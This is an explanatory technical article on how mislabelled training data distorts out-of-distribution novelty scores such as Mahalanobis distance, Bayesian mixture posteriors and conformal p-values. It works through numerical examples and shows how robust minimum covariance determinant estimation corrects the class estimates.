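# How label noise in training data distorts novelty scores, and what robust estimation can do about it

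## Novelty scores, known classes and label noise

Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the *known classes*, which are the classes with labelled examples in a model's training data. An input from a known class is *in-distribution*, and any other input is out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a car given to an animal classifier. A detector learns what the known classes look like from labelled examples, so wrong labels can affect which inputs it later treats as new.

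An ordinary classifier must choose one of its listed classes for every input. Its last step, the softmax function, turns the network's raw outputs (the logits) into positive numbers that sum to one across those classes, and the classifier picks the class with the largest number. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. They worry about a medical model that gives confident diagnoses for cases it should pass to a doctor. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call such confident errors "silent failures".

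A detector decides whether to accept the classifier's answer. It computes a *novelty score*, a number that grows as the input looks less like the known classes, and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. According to *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), the system can then ask for human help, move to a safe state or make no prediction. In some fields, the rejected inputs are the interesting ones. In food testing, for example, a group of samples that fits no known class may reveal an adulterant nobody had identified, according to *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning* (Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy, 2020).

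### Distance to the nearest class

Let $x$ be a list of $p$ measurements on an input. For an image these are usually *features*, the numbers a neural network computes just before its output. Each known class $j$ has a mean $\hat\mu_j$ and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma_j$, its *scatter*, which records how widely the class spreads and in which directions. The squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the class, and the novelty score built on it, are

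$$d_j^2(x) = (x-\hat\mu_j)^\top \hat\Sigma_j^{-1}(x-\hat\mu_j), \qquad s(x)=\min_j d_j^2(x).$$

The inverse matrix measures distance in units of the class's spread. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, with no correlation between them. A point 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the wide axis and 16 if it lies along the narrow one.

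Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought this score to neural networks. They replaced the separate scatters with a single shared one, the average of the class scatters weighted by class size:

$$\hat\Sigma = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\hat\Sigma_j,$$

where $n_j$ of the $N$ training units carry label $j$. Part of the attraction is practical. With 1,024 features a scatter matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, supplies only about 1,200 training images per class. The price is an assumption that every class has the same shape, and a wrong label in one class now enters the distance to all of them.

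The assumption that classes share the same spread often fails even with good labels. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measured how far the spread of individual classes departs from the shared spread, and got 0.26 for the image network SwinV2-B and 0.05 for another, a vision transformer. SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis score accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on the transformer.

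### The posterior probability of novelty

A mixture model gives novelty a place of its own. Denti, Cappozzo and Greselin (2020), in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Semiparametric Model for Novelty Detection with Robust Prior Information*, treat each test input as a draw from one of $J$ known classes, each with a Gaussian density $\phi$, or from a *novelty component* with density $f_0$, which stands for everything else. If $\pi_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the test data and $\pi_0$ the share of novelty, Bayes' rule gives

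$$P(\text{novel}\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0 f_0(x)}{\pi_0 f_0(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\phi(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$

So an input is probably novel when its density under the novelty component, multiplied by the share of inputs that are novel, exceeds its density under the known classes multiplied by their share. Suppose an input has density 0.001 under the known classes together and 0.02 under the novelty component. If a tenth of the test data is novel, the formula gives a probability of 0.002/0.0029, or 69%, that the input is novel. If only a fiftieth is novel, the probability is 29%.

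The formula uses densities, which are related to distances but are not the same thing. For a Gaussian class,

$$-2\log\phi(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)=d_j^2(x)+\log|\Sigma_j|+p\log 2\pi,$$

where $|\Sigma_j|$, the determinant, grows with the volume the class occupies. Under a shared scatter the last two terms are equal for all classes and only distance matters. With separate scatters, a wide class has a lower density than a compact one at the same Mahalanobis distance, because it spreads its probability over more room.

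A full Bayesian treatment also treats the means, scatters and shares as uncertain. It sets priors on them from the training set, updates these with the test data and averages over the resulting posterior distribution. The *posterior probability of novelty* for one input therefore depends on the other test inputs. A tight cluster of unusual test inputs, for example, can raise the estimate of $\pi_0$ and reshape $f_0$, which makes each member more likely to be classed as novel. A Mahalanobis score with fixed class estimates, by contrast, is computed for each input separately.

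### Other scores

Softmax confidence, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, is the largest softmax probability, and a low value counts as a sign of novelty. The k-nearest-neighbour score from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) is the distance from an input's features, scaled to length one, to those of the k-th closest training example. It assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. The energy score is $-\log\sum_k \exp(z_k)$ over the logits $z_k$, and it retains their overall size, which softmax discards. No score is best in every setting, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that which scores are competitive varies with the geometry of the features a network has learned.

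### Kinds of label noise

A training unit has *label noise* when it carries the label of a class it does not belong to. The usual notation is a transition matrix,

$$T_{ik}(x)=P(\text{recorded label } k \mid \text{true class } i,\ \text{input } x),$$

and the common types of noise differ in what the matrix depends on.

Under *uniform* noise, every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$ classes. With ten classes of equal size and $\epsilon$ at 18%, the examples labelled "automobile" would include about 2% from each of the nine other classes. Under *class-conditional* noise, the chances depend on the true class, so most of the examples mislabelled "automobile" might be trucks. Under *instance-dependent* noise, they also depend on the individual input, and a blurred truck is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp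 one. Statisticians call these three types noise completely at random (NCAR), noise at random (NAR) and noise not at random (NNAR). Crowd labelling can produce more than one type. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) classifies random slips as uniform noise and errors on images that people find hard as instance-dependent noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that no three-way division is universally accepted.

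Real label errors appear to be instance-dependent. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human labels for well-known image sets and found that annotators confused trucks and automobiles at rates of roughly 25% to 30%, far above other pairs. Statistical tests also showed that the error pattern varied between images of the same class. Experiments that flip labels uniformly are common because they are easy to run, but they test a simpler problem than the one practitioners face.

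An *outlier* has unusual measurements, perhaps because an instrument failed, but its label may be correct. A unit's true class may also be missing from the list of classes. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the example of a chair labelled "chihuahua" in a dataset of dog breeds, where no label on the list is correct. This is called *open-set* noise, as opposed to *closed-set* noise, where the true class is on the list. Open-set noise is awkward for novelty detection because the training data then contain, under a familiar name, the kind of object the detector should reject. Below, "label noise" means closed-set noise, and *contamination* covers all training units that do not belong where they are filed, including outliers.

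The test data also have outliers. Denti and colleagues reserve "novelty" for test units that share a pattern and treat isolated outliers as noise, but they acknowledge that the distinction can be vague. For example, the first few specimens of a new species may look like measurement errors until more arrive.

### How often real labels are wrong

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Wei and colleagues had three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label each of its 50,000 training images, then compared the answers with the original labels. They released several versions, together known as CIFAR-10N, and did the same for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with one worker per image. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) used Clothing1M, which consists of product pictures from shopping websites. They used the subset that has both a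 noisy and a clean label, with 24,637 images for training.

| Training labels | Classes | Where the labels come from | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 10 | Majority vote of three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, random | 10 | One worker per image | 17.23% to 18.12% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 10 | A wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | 100 | One worker per image | 40.20% |
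| Clothing1M subset | 14 | Shopping websites | 38.26% |

These figures measure different things. The 40% for the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N comes from a rule that selects for mistakes; collecting one label per image would have given about 18%. The 40% for CIFAR-100N is the error rate of single workers, though some of its images have more than one defensible label. Voting greatly reduces errors but can't remove those that all the workers share. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images and were all correct on 59.79%, so they agreed on the same wrong label for roughly 240 images.

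### Measuring a detector

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random scoring gives 50% on average. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

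A few in-distribution inputs with unusually high novelty scores can raise FPR95 sharply while lowering AUROC only slightly. Suppose 20 in-distribution inputs have scores of 1 through 20, and four OOD inputs score 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The OOD input has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 70 of the 80 pairs, so AUROC is 87.5%. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, the threshold must be just above 19. That admits two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. Now suppose the two highest in-distribution scores rise from 19 and 20 to 40 and 41. AUROC falls to 82.5%, but the threshold must rise above 40, which admits all four OOD inputs and raises FPR95 to 100%.

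Both numbers also depend on the OOD inputs in the test. On one network for CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 9.24% for the Mahalanobis score when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, and 83.50% when they were photographs of places. The nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 27.97% on the house numbers and 47.84% on the places. Test sets can also contain mislabelled images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images from a popular OOD set of places and found an object from a known ImageNet class in 59.5% of the images they could judge. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is counted as wrong. Papers also define FPR95 differently. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of *familiar* inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves AUROC unchanged.

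Accuracy on the known classes cannot replace either measure. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform label noise, using methods designed to resist it. Two of these methods had similar accuracies, 74.6% and 77.0%, but their AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the training data were 47.8% and 77.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

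### Three remedies

Robust estimation computes each class's mean and scatter so that a minority of bad units cannot dominate them. Denti and colleagues use the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which relies on the most compact subset of a class. Correction by unlabelled test data uses the new inputs to revise the estimates of the known classes, as when Cappozzo and colleagues fit known and hidden classes to the training and test sets together. Noise-resistant training acts earlier, by changing how the network learns its features. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) attempt this in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* by combining a training loss that allows for wrong labels with a penalty on features that deviate from the common class structure.

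## How mislabelled training units distort a novelty score

Wrong labels change a known class's estimated mean and scatter by amounts that follow from a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the units labelled A really belong to class B. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the true means and $d=\mu_B-\mu_A$ the gap between them. With many units, the estimated mean of A approaches

$$\tilde\mu_A=(1-e)\mu_A+e\mu_B=\mu_A+e\,d.$$

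The estimated scatter has two parts. One is the spread of the units around their own true means. The other arises because neither true mean coincides with the estimated one: the genuine A units centre on a point $e\,d$ behind it, and the B units on a point $(1-e)d$ ahead of it. Weighting the squares of these offsets by the share of each group gives $(1-e)e^2dd^\top+e(1-e)^2dd^\top=e(1-e)dd^\top$. If both classes have the same true scatter $\Sigma$, then

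$$\tilde\Sigma_A=\Sigma+e(1-e)\,dd^\top.$$

This holds even if the classes are not Gaussian. The extra term increases the class's variance only along the line joining the two means. The increase grows with the square of the distance between the means, while the shift in the class mean grows in proportion to that distance. A few wrong labels from a distant class can therefore multiply the variance while barely moving the mean.

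### A new class passes as known

In an invented example, class A has its mean at (−4, −4) and class B at (4, 4). Each has a variance of 1 in every direction, and 12% of the units labelled with either class belong to the other. The difference between the means is (8, 8), which has a squared length of 128. The mislabelled units move the estimated mean of A to (−3.04, −3.04) and raise its estimated variance along the diagonal from 1 to $1+0.12\times0.88\times128$, or about 14.5. The variance perpendicular to the diagonal stays at 1. By symmetry, the estimated mean of B moves to (3.04, 3.04), and its variances change as A's do.

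Suppose a new class appears at (0, 0), halfway between the two known classes, also with a variance of 1. Its centre is truly 5.66 standard deviations from each known class. Under the contaminated estimates, its distance from the mean of A is 4.30 and the standard deviation in that direction is 3.81, so its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.13. The usual cut-off is the square root of the 97.5% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017, *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*), which is about 2.7 in two dimensions. The centre of the new class is well inside this cut-off, and so are about 99% of its units, compared with fewer than 1% under the correct estimates.

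Far less noise would have been enough:

| Wrong labels in each class | Variance along the diagonal | Distance of the new class's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5.66 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 3.68 |
| 2% | 3.5 | 2.90 |
| 3% | 4.7 | 2.45 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 1.91 |
| 12% | 14.5 | 1.13 |

Moving the known classes further apart doesn't help, because it increases their scatter as well as their distance from the new class. At 12% noise, the distance of the midpoint cannot exceed $0.38/\sqrt{0.12\times0.88}$, or about 1.17, however far apart A and B are.

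Setting the threshold from held-out data instead of a chi-squared table, as practitioners often do, can't restore the separation that the score has lost. Suppose they set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly labelled test units from A and B. These units also look closer than they should, so the threshold falls to about 2.0, and the detector still accepts about 92% of the new class.

The effect depends heavily on the direction of the new class. A class centred at (4, −4) lies off to the side of the line between A and B. Its distance from either known class falls from 8 to 5.8, but the detector still rejects it easily. In a network with hundreds of features, confusion between a single pair of classes inflates the variance in only one direction. Confusion among many classes inflates it in more directions, up to the whole space that the class means span.

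*MahaVar* (2026) describes the standard Mahalanobis detector as using a scatter shared across classes, which spreads this inflation from one class to the others. If A were one of ten equally sized classes and the other nine were perfectly labelled, the pooled variance along the diagonal would still rise from 1 to about 2.35. An input four standard deviations from a clean class in that direction would appear to be 2.6 away, inside the cut-off.

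Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, identify the same weakness in image networks, but attribute it to outlying training features rather than specifically to wrong labels. They argue that outliers inflate the variance in certain directions, which makes the distance less sensitive to OOD inputs that lie in those directions. They correct for this by shrinking the covariance along the direction of each incoming input, within the part of feature space where the training data vary least.

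### Why the damage is hard to see

Mislabelled units distort the estimate of the class they are filed under, which makes them harder to detect. The centre of class B is 11.3 standard deviations from the true class A, but only 2.6 from the contaminated estimate, just inside the cut-off. About 44% of the B units filed under A would pass a check meant to detect them. Statisticians call this *masking*. Hubert and colleagues show it with measurements of malic acid and proline, an amino acid, in 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances suggest three mild outliers, while distances from a robust fit show eight. With all 13 chemical measurements, seven wines stand out clearly under the robust fit, but the ordinary distances flag none of them.

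*Swamping* is the opposite error, in which a distorted fit makes good units look anomalous. Both errors can occur at once. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) simulates 200 cases, 20 of them outliers, and its classical regression fit misses contaminated cases while flagging many clean ones.

Classification accuracy may not reveal the problem either. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) analyses linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that assumes Gaussian classes with a shared scatter, when labels in two classes flip at the same rate. With enough data, the boundary it learns is parallel to the ideal one at any noise rate below one half. In the example here, the two boundaries coincide because the classes are equal in size. The classifier therefore assigns A and B units just as accurately as it would with perfect labels, but the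 detector built on the same means and scatter accepts nearly every unit of the new class.

### A flexible novelty component takes over the known class

A mixture model with a novelty component can make the reverse mistake with the same bad estimates. The reason is that a mixture compares densities, which depend on the log determinant of the scatter as well as on distance. Genuine test units of A have an average squared distance of 2.00 from the true class and 1.20 from the contaminated one, so by distance alone they seem to fit *better* than before. But the log determinant rises by 2.68, because the contaminated class spreads its probability over a region that is mostly empty. The net loss in log density per unit is

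$$\tfrac12\,(1.20-2.00)+\tfrac12\,(2.68)\approx0.94\ \text{nats}.$$

If the test set contains 200 genuine A units, a new component with the true mean and scatter of A fits them better than the contaminated class does by about 187 nats of log-likelihood. Each nat multiplies the likelihood by about 2.7.

The mean and scatter of a fresh component aren't known in advance, so a Bayesian model must average over all the values the prior allows. Most of these fit badly, so the averaging lowers the likelihood by an amount that depends on how vague the prior is. In their simulations, Denti and colleagues use a very broad prior for new components, centred on the origin and carrying as much information about a component's mean as a hundredth of one observation. Under that prior, the averaging lowers the log-likelihood by about 15 nats for a component of 200 units at (−4, −4). The prior on the mixture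 shares adds a further penalty, but this grows at most with the logarithm of the number of units. The gain from a fresh component grows in proportion to the number of units, and it exceeds a penalty of about 15 nats at around ten units.

Individual units then move to the novelty component. At the true centre of A, the contaminated class has a density of 0.039 and the novelty component 0.159. If the two had equal shares of the test data, a unit at that point would have an 80% posterior probability of novelty. Each unit that moves raises the novelty component's share and lowers that of the known class, which causes more units to move. The model ends up with a class A that has hardly any members and a "new" class that is really A. Denti and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulation with a similar layout.

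The same mixture does find the truly new class at (0, 0). That class's units lose about 1.5 nats each under the contaminated classes, so they too gain from a component of their own. But a high posterior probability of novelty no longer distinguishes new classes from familiar ones, because the flexible mixture can reject both. The distance score also fails to separate them, because it accepts both.

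### When to expect each error

The novelty component must be able to adapt to a tight cluster. Suppose it is instead a fixed uniform density of about 0.0011 over a 30-by-30 square and accounts for a tenth of the test data. The contaminated classes have a density of about 0.022 at (0, 0), so the posterior probability of novelty there is under 1%. With correct class estimates, it would be above 99.9%. A mixture with a broad, fixed novelty component therefore errs in the same direction as the distance score and misses the new class.

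Absorption also depends on the model keeping the known class A close to its contaminated training estimate. If A can move freely towards the test data, it can lose the extra variance and keep its members. A class with only a handful of test units may also stay where it is because the better fit does not outweigh the penalty for adding a component.

Both errors shrink when the confused classes lie close together. With the same 12% noise but a gap of two standard deviations, genuine units lose about 0.05 nats each, or roughly 10 nats over 200 units, which is less than the penalty for adding a component. At three standard deviations the total loss is about 25 nats, and absorption becomes likely again. Real labelling errors are more common between similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles. Errors that depend on the individual input may do even less damage if the mislabelled trucks are mostly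 the ones that look like automobiles, because the effective gap is then smaller than the distance between the class means.

The example is harsh because its classes are far apart, its labelling errors don't depend on the input, and the new class sits at the worst possible point. It also treats the measurements as fixed. In a neural network, wrong labels can change the features, which is the problem Al Azad and Ibrahim address.

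### Contaminated thresholds

Wrong labels can also enter after training, through the held-out data that set the threshold. *Conformal* tests make this step explicit. They rank the novelty score $s$ of an input against the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of held-out units from the known classes, the *reference set*, and compute a p-value:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

The test rejects the input as an outlier if $\hat p\le\alpha$. If the reference units are clean, come from the same population as the familiar inputs, and were not used to train the score, the test rejects a familiar input with probability at most $\alpha$, however poor the score is. This bound limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the test will detect new classes, as the clean threshold of 2.0 in the earlier example shows.

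A wrong label in the reference set affects some scores but not others. The distance to the *nearest* class does not depend on the label of the unit being scored, so if a held-out truck is labelled "automobile", neither its distance nor the threshold changes. Only units from outside all the known classes distort a pooled reference set of this kind.

Mislabelled units have a different effect on class-by-class tests such as *MMDCP* (2025), which computes a separate p-value for each class from a Mahalanobis-type distance and calls an input an outlier if the test rejects it for every class. Here, a B unit in A's reference set acts as an outlier with a very large score. In the worked example, if the estimates of A are correct and its reference set is clean, the 95% threshold is 2.45. If 3% of the reference units come from B, the threshold rises to 2.79 and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to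 2.1%. At 12%, the share of B units exceeds the 5% that the threshold is meant to exclude, and the threshold jumps to above 11. The test then accepts the new class as A, even though the class estimates are correct, because the new class's true distance of 5.66 is below the threshold.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. For a reference set of $n_0$ genuine units and $n_1$ outliers, the false-alarm rate satisfies

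$$P(\hat p\le\alpha)\le\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\Big(1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat F_1(\hat Q)\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat F_1(\hat Q)$ is the share of the outliers whose scores do not exceed the threshold. When outliers mostly score high, the bracket is positive and the test gives fewer false alarms than its target allows. It also detects less. When outliers score unusually low, the bracket turns negative and false alarms can exceed the target. The two risks are unequal. Even if every outlier scored below the threshold, the bound would rise only to about $\alpha/(1-e)$, which at 12% contamination turns a 5% target into 5.7%. In the other direction, false alarms can fall to zero and detection can fall with them.

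Their experiments show how much contamination can affect detection. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other image collections as outliers, with a target false-alarm rate of 1% and the same contamination in the training and reference sets. The table gives averages over the six collections and 100 random splits, with detection rates expressed as multiples of the rate for the untreated contaminated set.

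| Outliers in the reference set | False alarms, untreated | Detection with a clean set | False alarms after deleting the highest scores | Detection after checking 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.7% | 1.17 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 | 2.7% | 1.52 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 | 3.6% | 1.79 |

At 5% contamination, a clean reference set would have caught nearly twice as many outliers. The advantage is smaller when the target is looser. At a target where the clean set gave 3% false alarms, it caught 1.45 times as many outliers as the set with 5% contamination.

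Araz and Spannowsky (2026) report a similar effect in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*. They simulated background events and let a signal leak into the reference set. With 5% leakage, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of about 0.9%. They warn that this protection against false alarms can fail if the leaked events have low scores or are also used to train the score.

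Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) ran the closest experiment on label noise in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*. They tested BCOPS, a conformal method that lists every class an input might plausibly belong to and abstains if the list is empty. They replaced training labels at random in two simulated datasets and in a set of handwritten digits, where 0 to 5 were the known classes and 6 to 9 appeared only in the test data. In all three, abstention on unseen classes dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise and recovered at higher levels. The lists for known inputs still included the right class about as often as the method guarantees, and slightly more often with more than two classes. The authors suspect that the lists had grown to include most or all of the classes, which would satisfy the guarantee but make the method nearly useless for finding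 new classes.

The direction of the distortion varies more in a related problem, choosing which predictions to trust. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, found that randomly replacing 5% to 15% of the calibration labels in a ten-class simulation made an existing method too cautious. With numerical outcomes, errors that averaged zero reduced the method's power to find good candidates by more than 20%, while errors that pushed the recorded values upwards led to too many false selections.

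### Cleaning the reference set

Deleting the reference units with the highest scores to remove outliers also removes genuine extremes, so the threshold drops too far. In experiments by Bashari and colleagues, this raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%, against a target of 1%, even though they deleted exactly as many units as there were outliers.

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, gives the condition for trimming to work. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction $p_c$ of clean units and $p_d$ of bad ones. Contamination falls from $e$ to

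$$\frac{e\,p_d}{(1-e)\,p_c+e\,p_d}.$$

A filter that keeps 95% of clean units and 20% of bad ones reduces 5% contamination to 1.1%. If it keeps both at the same rate, contamination stays at 5%. Wang points out that filters based only on the measurements cannot detect errors that affect labels alone and leave the distribution of the measurements unchanged. Among clean units, whether the filter keeps a unit must also be unrelated to its novelty score. Otherwise the filter itself will distort the threshold, as deleting the highest scores does.

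Checking labels by hand avoids that distortion. Bashari and colleagues had the 50 highest-scoring units annotated and removed only the confirmed outliers. As the table shows, this recovered most of the lost detection and kept false alarms at or below the target. Using the same 50 annotations to build a small random reference set failed completely at the 1% target, because the smallest p-value 50 units can produce is 1/51, or about 2%. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a small clean set with a large one containing about 5% outliers. On tabular data, its detection rate comes close to that of a fully cleaned set.

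## The case for estimating each known class robustly

Checking labels by hand can repair a detector's threshold, but it doesn't correct the distorted means and scatters of the known classes. Robust estimation corrects these directly, without checking any labels. Its advocates reason that a mislabelled unit usually lies far from the class it is assigned to, because its measurements come from another class. An estimator that leaves out the units least compatible with the rest should therefore recover the class, provided enough of the units are correctly labelled.

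The approach grew out of work on fitting lines. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, simulated 30 points around a line with a slope of 1 and added a cluster of 20 outlying points. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gave a slope of −0.47. Minimising the median squared error gave 0.97, because the median doesn't depend on how large the biggest errors are. In the same paper, he proposed a similar method for estimating means and scatters, now known as the *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD).

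### The most compact subset

Suppose a class has $n$ labelled units with $p$ features each. The user chooses a subset size $h$, at least half of $n$. Every subset $H$ of $h$ units has a mean $m_H$ and a covariance matrix $S_H$, and the MCD uses the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant:

$$H^*=\arg\min_{|H|=h}\det S_H,\qquad \hat\mu=m_{H^*},\qquad \hat\Sigma=c_0\,S_{H^*}.$$

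The determinant reflects the volume of the ellipsoid that encloses the bulk of the data (*Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD*, 2019). Including a unit from a distant class would stretch that ellipsoid, so the most compact subset tends to exclude such units. The *trimming level* is the fraction of units left out, $1-h/n$.

The central part of a class has less spread than the whole class, and the *consistency factor* $c_0$ corrects for this. If $\alpha=h/n$ and $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, then for a Gaussian class

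$$c_0=\frac{\alpha}{P(\chi^2_{p+2}\le q_\alpha)}.$$

With two features and 75% of the units kept, the factor is 1.86.

An estimator's *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can carry it arbitrarily far from the truth. For an ordinary mean that fraction is $1/n$, since a single wild value is enough. Hubert and colleagues give the breakdown point of the MCD as

$$\frac{\min(n-h+1,\;h-p)}{n},$$

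provided that no more than $p$ of the original units lie on a common flat surface. The two terms correspond to two kinds of failure. Once there are $n-h+1$ bad units, every subset of size $h$ contains at least one, and the scatter can grow without limit. A detector built on it would accept nearly everything. Alternatively, $h-p$ bad units can line up with $p$ good ones to form a subset with no volume at all. The scatter then collapses, and the detector rejects nearly everything. For a class of 100 units with two features and $h=75$, it takes 26 bad units to break the estimate.

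No choice of $h$ raises the breakdown point above 50%. Rousseeuw points out that when more than half the sample is contaminated, we can't tell the good part from the bad. He also warns that a high breakdown point is necessary but not sufficient for a good method. It rules out unlimited errors, but not large finite ones.

### How FAST-MCD finds the subset

A class of 100 units has about $2.4\times10^{23}$ subsets of size 75, far too many to check. Hubert and colleagues date the wide use of the MCD to 1999, when a fast approximate algorithm, FAST-MCD, became available. It works as follows:

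1. Draw $p+1$ units at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of all $n$ units from this fit, and keep the $h$ closest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those $h$ units, measure all $n$ distances again, and keep the $h$ closest. This is a *concentration step*, or C-step.
4. Take two C-steps from each of many random starts, then continue with only the ten subsets that have the lowest determinants, until their determinants stop falling.
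5. Return the subset with the lowest determinant.

The starting draw is small so that it is more likely to be clean. If 12 of 100 units have wrong labels, three random units all have correct labels 68% of the time, while 75 random units all do about five times in a billion. This advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. With 50 features and the same share of wrong labels in a large class, only about one starting draw in 680 is clean. A later version, DetMCD, replaces the random draws with six fixed starting estimates, including one based on the ranks of the measurements.

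A C-step can never raise the determinant. Let $H_1$ be the current subset, with mean $m_1$ and covariance $S_1$ (here dividing by $h$). The average squared distance of its units from their own fit is always $p$:

$$\frac1h\sum_{i\in H_1}(x_i-m_1)^\top S_1^{-1}(x_i-m_1)=\operatorname{tr}(S_1^{-1}S_1)=p.$$

The new subset $H_2$ contains the $h$ closest units, so its average squared distance from the old fit is at most $p$. Measuring from the mean of $H_2$ instead of $m_1$ cannot raise this average, because a mean minimises the sum of squared distances. So $\operatorname{tr}(S_1^{-1}S_2)\le p$. The trace is the sum of the $p$ eigenvalues of $S_1^{-1}S_2$, so their average is at most 1. Because none of them is negative, their product is also at most 1. The product equals $\det S_2/\det S_1$, so $\det S_2\le\det S_1$.

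There are finitely many subsets, so the steps must eventually stop. However, *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that the final subset is not guaranteed to have the lowest determinant of all, which is why the algorithm tries many starts.

### A class of ten units

Suppose ten units carry the label A and have one measurement each: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 19 and 21. The last two are mislabelled and belong to class B. The ordinary mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 6.5, so the B units are 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. The usual cut-off for one feature is 2.24, so neither is flagged as an outlier.

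Suppose $h=7$ and the first random draw is 8 and 19. The seven units closest to their mean of 13.5 are 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 19 and 21, which have a mean of 10.9 and a variance of 41.8. The seven units closest to 10.9 are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, with a variance of 5.8. This one C-step removed both mislabeled units, even though the starting draw contained one of them, and another step selects the same seven units.

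A draw of 3 and 5 leads to a better subset, the units from 2 to 8, which have a variance of 4.7. With one feature, the best subset is always a run of neighbouring values, and a check of the four possible runs confirms that 4.7 is the lowest variance. The MCD estimate of the mean is therefore 5.

The consistency factor for $\alpha=0.7$ is 3.23, which raises the variance from 4.7 to 15.1. The eight genuine units have a variance of 7.1. The factor is too large here because it is derived for the case where all the discarded units are extremes of a single Gaussian class, and two of these three were mislabeled. Even so, the B units are now 3.6 and 4.1 standard deviations from the mean, and a detector would flag both.

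*Reweighting* recovers some of the lost precision. It uses the first robust fit only to decide which units lie inside the cut-off, then computes the mean and scatter from all the units that do. In this example, it brings back the unit at 10 and leaves out the two from B. The mean becomes 5.6 and the variance, after a much smaller correction factor, becomes 8.4. The B units now lie farther out, at 4.6 and 5.3 standard deviations from the mean.

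The same method corrects the estimates in the earlier two-dimensional example, in which 12% of the units labelled A came from a class 11.3 standard deviations away. With many units and 25% trimming, the estimated mean of A returns to its true position. The variance along the diagonal, which wrong labels had raised from 1 to 14.5, falls to 1.24, or 1.05 after reweighting. The estimated distance from A to the centre of the new class rises from 1.13 to 5.5 standard deviations, close to the true value of 5.66. The detector again accepts fewer than 1% of the new class.

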